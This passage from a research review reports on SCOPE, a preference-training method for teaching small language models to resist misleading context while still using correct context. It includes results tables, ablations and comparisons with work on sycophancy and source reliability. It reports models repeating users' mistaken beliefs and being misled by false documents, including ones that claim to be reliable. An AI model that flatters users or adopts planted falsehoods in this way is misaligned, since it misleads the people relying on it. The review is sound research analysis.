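Sun and colleagues compared SCOPE with four other methods. One is a warning, used without training, that context may be unreliable and that the model should solve the task independently if the two conflict. Supervised fine-tuning uses SCOPE's prompts and preferred responses but not the rejected ones. Misleading-only DPO trains on the misleading version and omits the other three. On-policy self-distillation trains the model on responses it writes during training, with diagnostic feedback.

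| Model and method | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Warning | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| Misleading-only DPO | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| Self-distillation | 93.2 | 80.3 | 95.9 | 91.2 | 20.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
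| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Warning | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| Misleading-only DPO | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| Self-distillation | 63.0 | 51.7 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 34.1 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

SCOPE cut SC2W by about half for Qwen and about a third for Llama, without lowering accuracy in any of the other versions. When the misleading context looked like a retrieved document, Qwen's SC2W fell from 52.0% to 24.7%, close to GPT-5.5's rate.

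The warning's SC2W was within 2 points of SCOPE's on both models, and the warning needs no training. SCOPE's advantage is mostly in the other three columns, where it scored up to 3 points higher. A developer who can't train the model loses fairly little by using the warning. Sun and colleagues did not report results for combining SCOPE with the warning, which might do better than either alone.

Supervised fine-tuning reduced SC2W about as much as SCOPE did, so the rejected responses were not needed to teach resistance to misleading context. They may have helped preserve other abilities, since Llama trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 6.5 points lower with correct context than Llama trained with SCOPE.

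Misleading-only DPO did the most damage, lowering Llama's accuracy with correct context from 78.5% to 56.4%. The same trained model answered 70.9% of questions correctly without context, so on at least 14.5% of all questions it was right without context but wrong when the context gave the correct answer. It had evidently learned to avoid the stated answer, since merely ignoring the context would have made the two scores about equal. Qwen's accuracy did not fall as sharply, and it still scored 95.4% with correct context.

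### Which parts of the data matter

Sun and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen3 4B with parts of the data removed or scrambled:

| Training pairs | Clean | Misleading | Correct | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four versions | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 16.3 |
| No correct contexts | 93.1 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 15.7 |
| No irrelevant contexts | 93.8 | 79.6 | 96.9 | 16.6 |
| No clean versions | 93.4 | 79.1 | 97.1 | 17.0 |
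| Unmatched or random pairs | 92.4 | 72.7 | 97.7 | 23.6 |

Matching the contexts mattered most, since removing it raised SC2W by 7.3 points. Dropping one of the context versions changed most scores by 1 or 2 points. When trained without correct contexts, Qwen resisted misleading ones very slightly better and used correct ones slightly worse. Both differences are in the expected direction but small enough to be chance.

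Sun and colleagues ran the experiment only on Qwen, which misleading-only DPO had hardly harmed, so it doesn't show what protected Llama from the collapse seen under that training. Either the correct contexts or the clean versions might have been enough to prevent it.

All these results come from one training seed, and the published error margins describe variation between questions, not between training runs. The margins for the other methods are approximations. The results cover only two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether larger models would respond the same way.

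### Transfer to three outside tests

None of the training questions came from the outside tests. GSM-IC adds an irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems, and GSM-Plus alters the wording or numbers of school mathematics problems. The third test checks whether a model repeats a user's mistaken belief. Sun and colleagues used 300 questions from each:

| Test | Qwen: untrained | Misleading-only DPO | SCOPE | Llama: untrained | Misleading-only DPO | SCOPE |
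|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC, correct | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| GSM-Plus, correct | 84.0 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 66.0 |
| User beliefs, correct | 57.0 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| User beliefs, repeated | 18.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

Only Llama's 10-point gain on GSM-IC is clearly too large to be chance, and misleading-only DPO produced nearly the same gain. After SCOPE training, the models were about as likely as before to repeat a user's belief. The training did no visible harm on new data, but there is little evidence that selective trust carried over. None of the outside tests supplied a correct document, so they could not measure whether the models would use one.

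MIST also adds only one context at a time, whereas a search often returns pages that disagree. *MisleadQA* tested six other models with a correct and a false passage together. The models gave the false answer to 38.1% of the questions when the false passage came first and to 3.9% when it came second. Nobody has reported such a test for SCOPE.

### Accepting a correction

A model that trusts context selectively should accept a correct answer from the context that it could not have found by itself. SCOPE's training does little to teach this, because the preferred response is the same under every context. A model that ignored all context could satisfy all four sets of pairs equally well. The correct contexts penalize a model that habitually contradicts the context, but not one that ignores it.

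The models could also already produce most of the preferred responses. Qwen produced 94% of its own in attempts at the clean questions, while Llama produced 62% this way and needed the private note for the rest. The responses to those harder questions look more like corrections, but the model still had to prefer the same response when the context supported a different answer. As with Context-DPO, the preferred responses do little to teach the model to tell the user about a conflict.

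The scores suggest that SCOPE preserved the use of correct context without improving it. After training, Llama scored 80.0% with correct context and 72.0% without any, so it was clearly still using the context. To see whether it used it better than before, the gain can be compared with the room for improvement:

net share of errors repaired = (correct-context accuracy − clean accuracy) / (100 − clean accuracy)

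Correct context repaired 30% of Llama's errors before training (9.0 / 30.5) and 29% after (8.0 / 28.0). Llama's higher score with correct context therefore came from answering more questions without the context's help. For Qwen, the share repaired fell from 65% to 62%, although Qwen had only about 50 errors to repair. Supervised fine-tuning did worse by this measure, at 18% for Llama.

These are net figures, because a few answers may have changed from right to wrong. A direct measure would cover only the questions the model first got wrong. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used such a measure on Llama 3.2 3B and three other models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. In their example, a model gives Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then corrects its answer after receiving a note about Max Bruch.

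Ma and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.2 3B to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. Before this training, the model corrected 64.1% of its errors when it received evidence. Afterwards, the correction rate was 18.1 points lower on fact-checking questions and 18.7 points lower on mathematics, but 5.0 and 6.9 points higher on two other datasets. When the training also included examples in which evidence should change the answer, Llama improved at both keeping correct answers and correcting errors on only two of the four datasets.

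In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) more directly tested the idea of giving the same answer in every context. They used four methods to train two models to answer the same with and without a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B". They then suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one on questions the models had got wrong unaided. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones, so the training had weakened the influence of suggestions in general.

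SCOPE seems more selective than the consistency methods, since its models kept most of the benefit of correct context. One likely reason is that its preferred responses are always right, whereas the consistency methods mostly train a model toward its own answer, right or wrong. But when Gupta and colleagues used one of those methods to train a model toward correct answers only, it still did not become selective. They also found that the effect mostly faded when the suggestion came after the answer options, a position not used in training. SCOPE needs a similar test with the context in different positions.

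Some of the strongest models that resist wrong suggestions also tend to reject correct ones. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from users and 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would have looked much better than Sonnet 5 if the tests had counted only wrong suggestions from users.

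### Letting the preferred response depend on the context

Training on cues that are right as often as they are wrong can teach a model to ignore them. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to disregard claims such as "90% of people choose X", which were right half the time in the training questions. They largely succeeded. Before training, a correct majority claim raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on their validation questions from 66.2% to 71.3%. After training, the model scored 80.8% with no claim and 78.3% with a correct one.

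Their tests offered two options, so a claim that was right half the time was no better than a guess. With four options, the same claim would be right twice as often as a guess, and a model that would otherwise guess should follow it. Correct and misleading contexts are also equally common in MIST, so ignoring them is not always best, even when their sources look identical.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, used preference pairs in which the right reaction varies. Two models debated trivia questions, and software scored each possible reply by whether it was correct and how many correct answers followed it. If a model's first answer was wrong, the preferred reply could be one that accepted the other model's correction. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three training runs:

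| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training on both improved both scores, though most of the gain was in resistance. Of two smaller models, one gained 1 point in acceptance and the other lost 6. Results also varied widely between runs. With training only to resist, the first score had a standard deviation of 16.5 points, which calls for caution in interpreting Llama 3.2 3B's single run of misleading-only DPO.

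Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at when Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer after this training. They could predict 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. So a model can learn to accept an answer it failed to produce, provided it rates that answer as plausible once someone suggests it. This helps with a sum that is easier to check than to solve, or a name the model only partly recalls, but much less with a fact that changed after training.

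For such facts, the model needs evidence about the source, and MIST deliberately provides none that separates correct contexts from misleading ones. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, put this evidence into the training data. Their model first reached an answer from several clues, which together made it right with probability p. A source then asserted the opposite and stated that it was right with probability r. The model should switch when the odds favor the source:

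r / (1 − r) > p / (1 − p), which is the same as r > p

A source that is right 75% of the time should change an answer the model gives 70% probability, but not one it gives 80%. After DPO on a balanced range of such cases, Qwen2.5 7B made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64%. The better supported its own answer was, the more reliable a source had to be to change it. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses reached only 50%.

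In earlier runs, the training labels did not depend on the source's reliability. Giving more weight to examples of accepting a claim in those runs raised acceptance of reliable sources from 0% to 97%, but rejection of sources no more accurate than a coin toss fell from 85% to 0%. No setting taught the model to distinguish the two kinds of source, and the untrained model distinguished them better.

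The clues and probabilities in this experiment are artificial, and few real documents state how often they are right. Yang and Yeung also found that the trained model relied on a source's own claim about its reliability, even when a separate audit contradicted it. A false document that claims to be reliable could presumably mislead the model.
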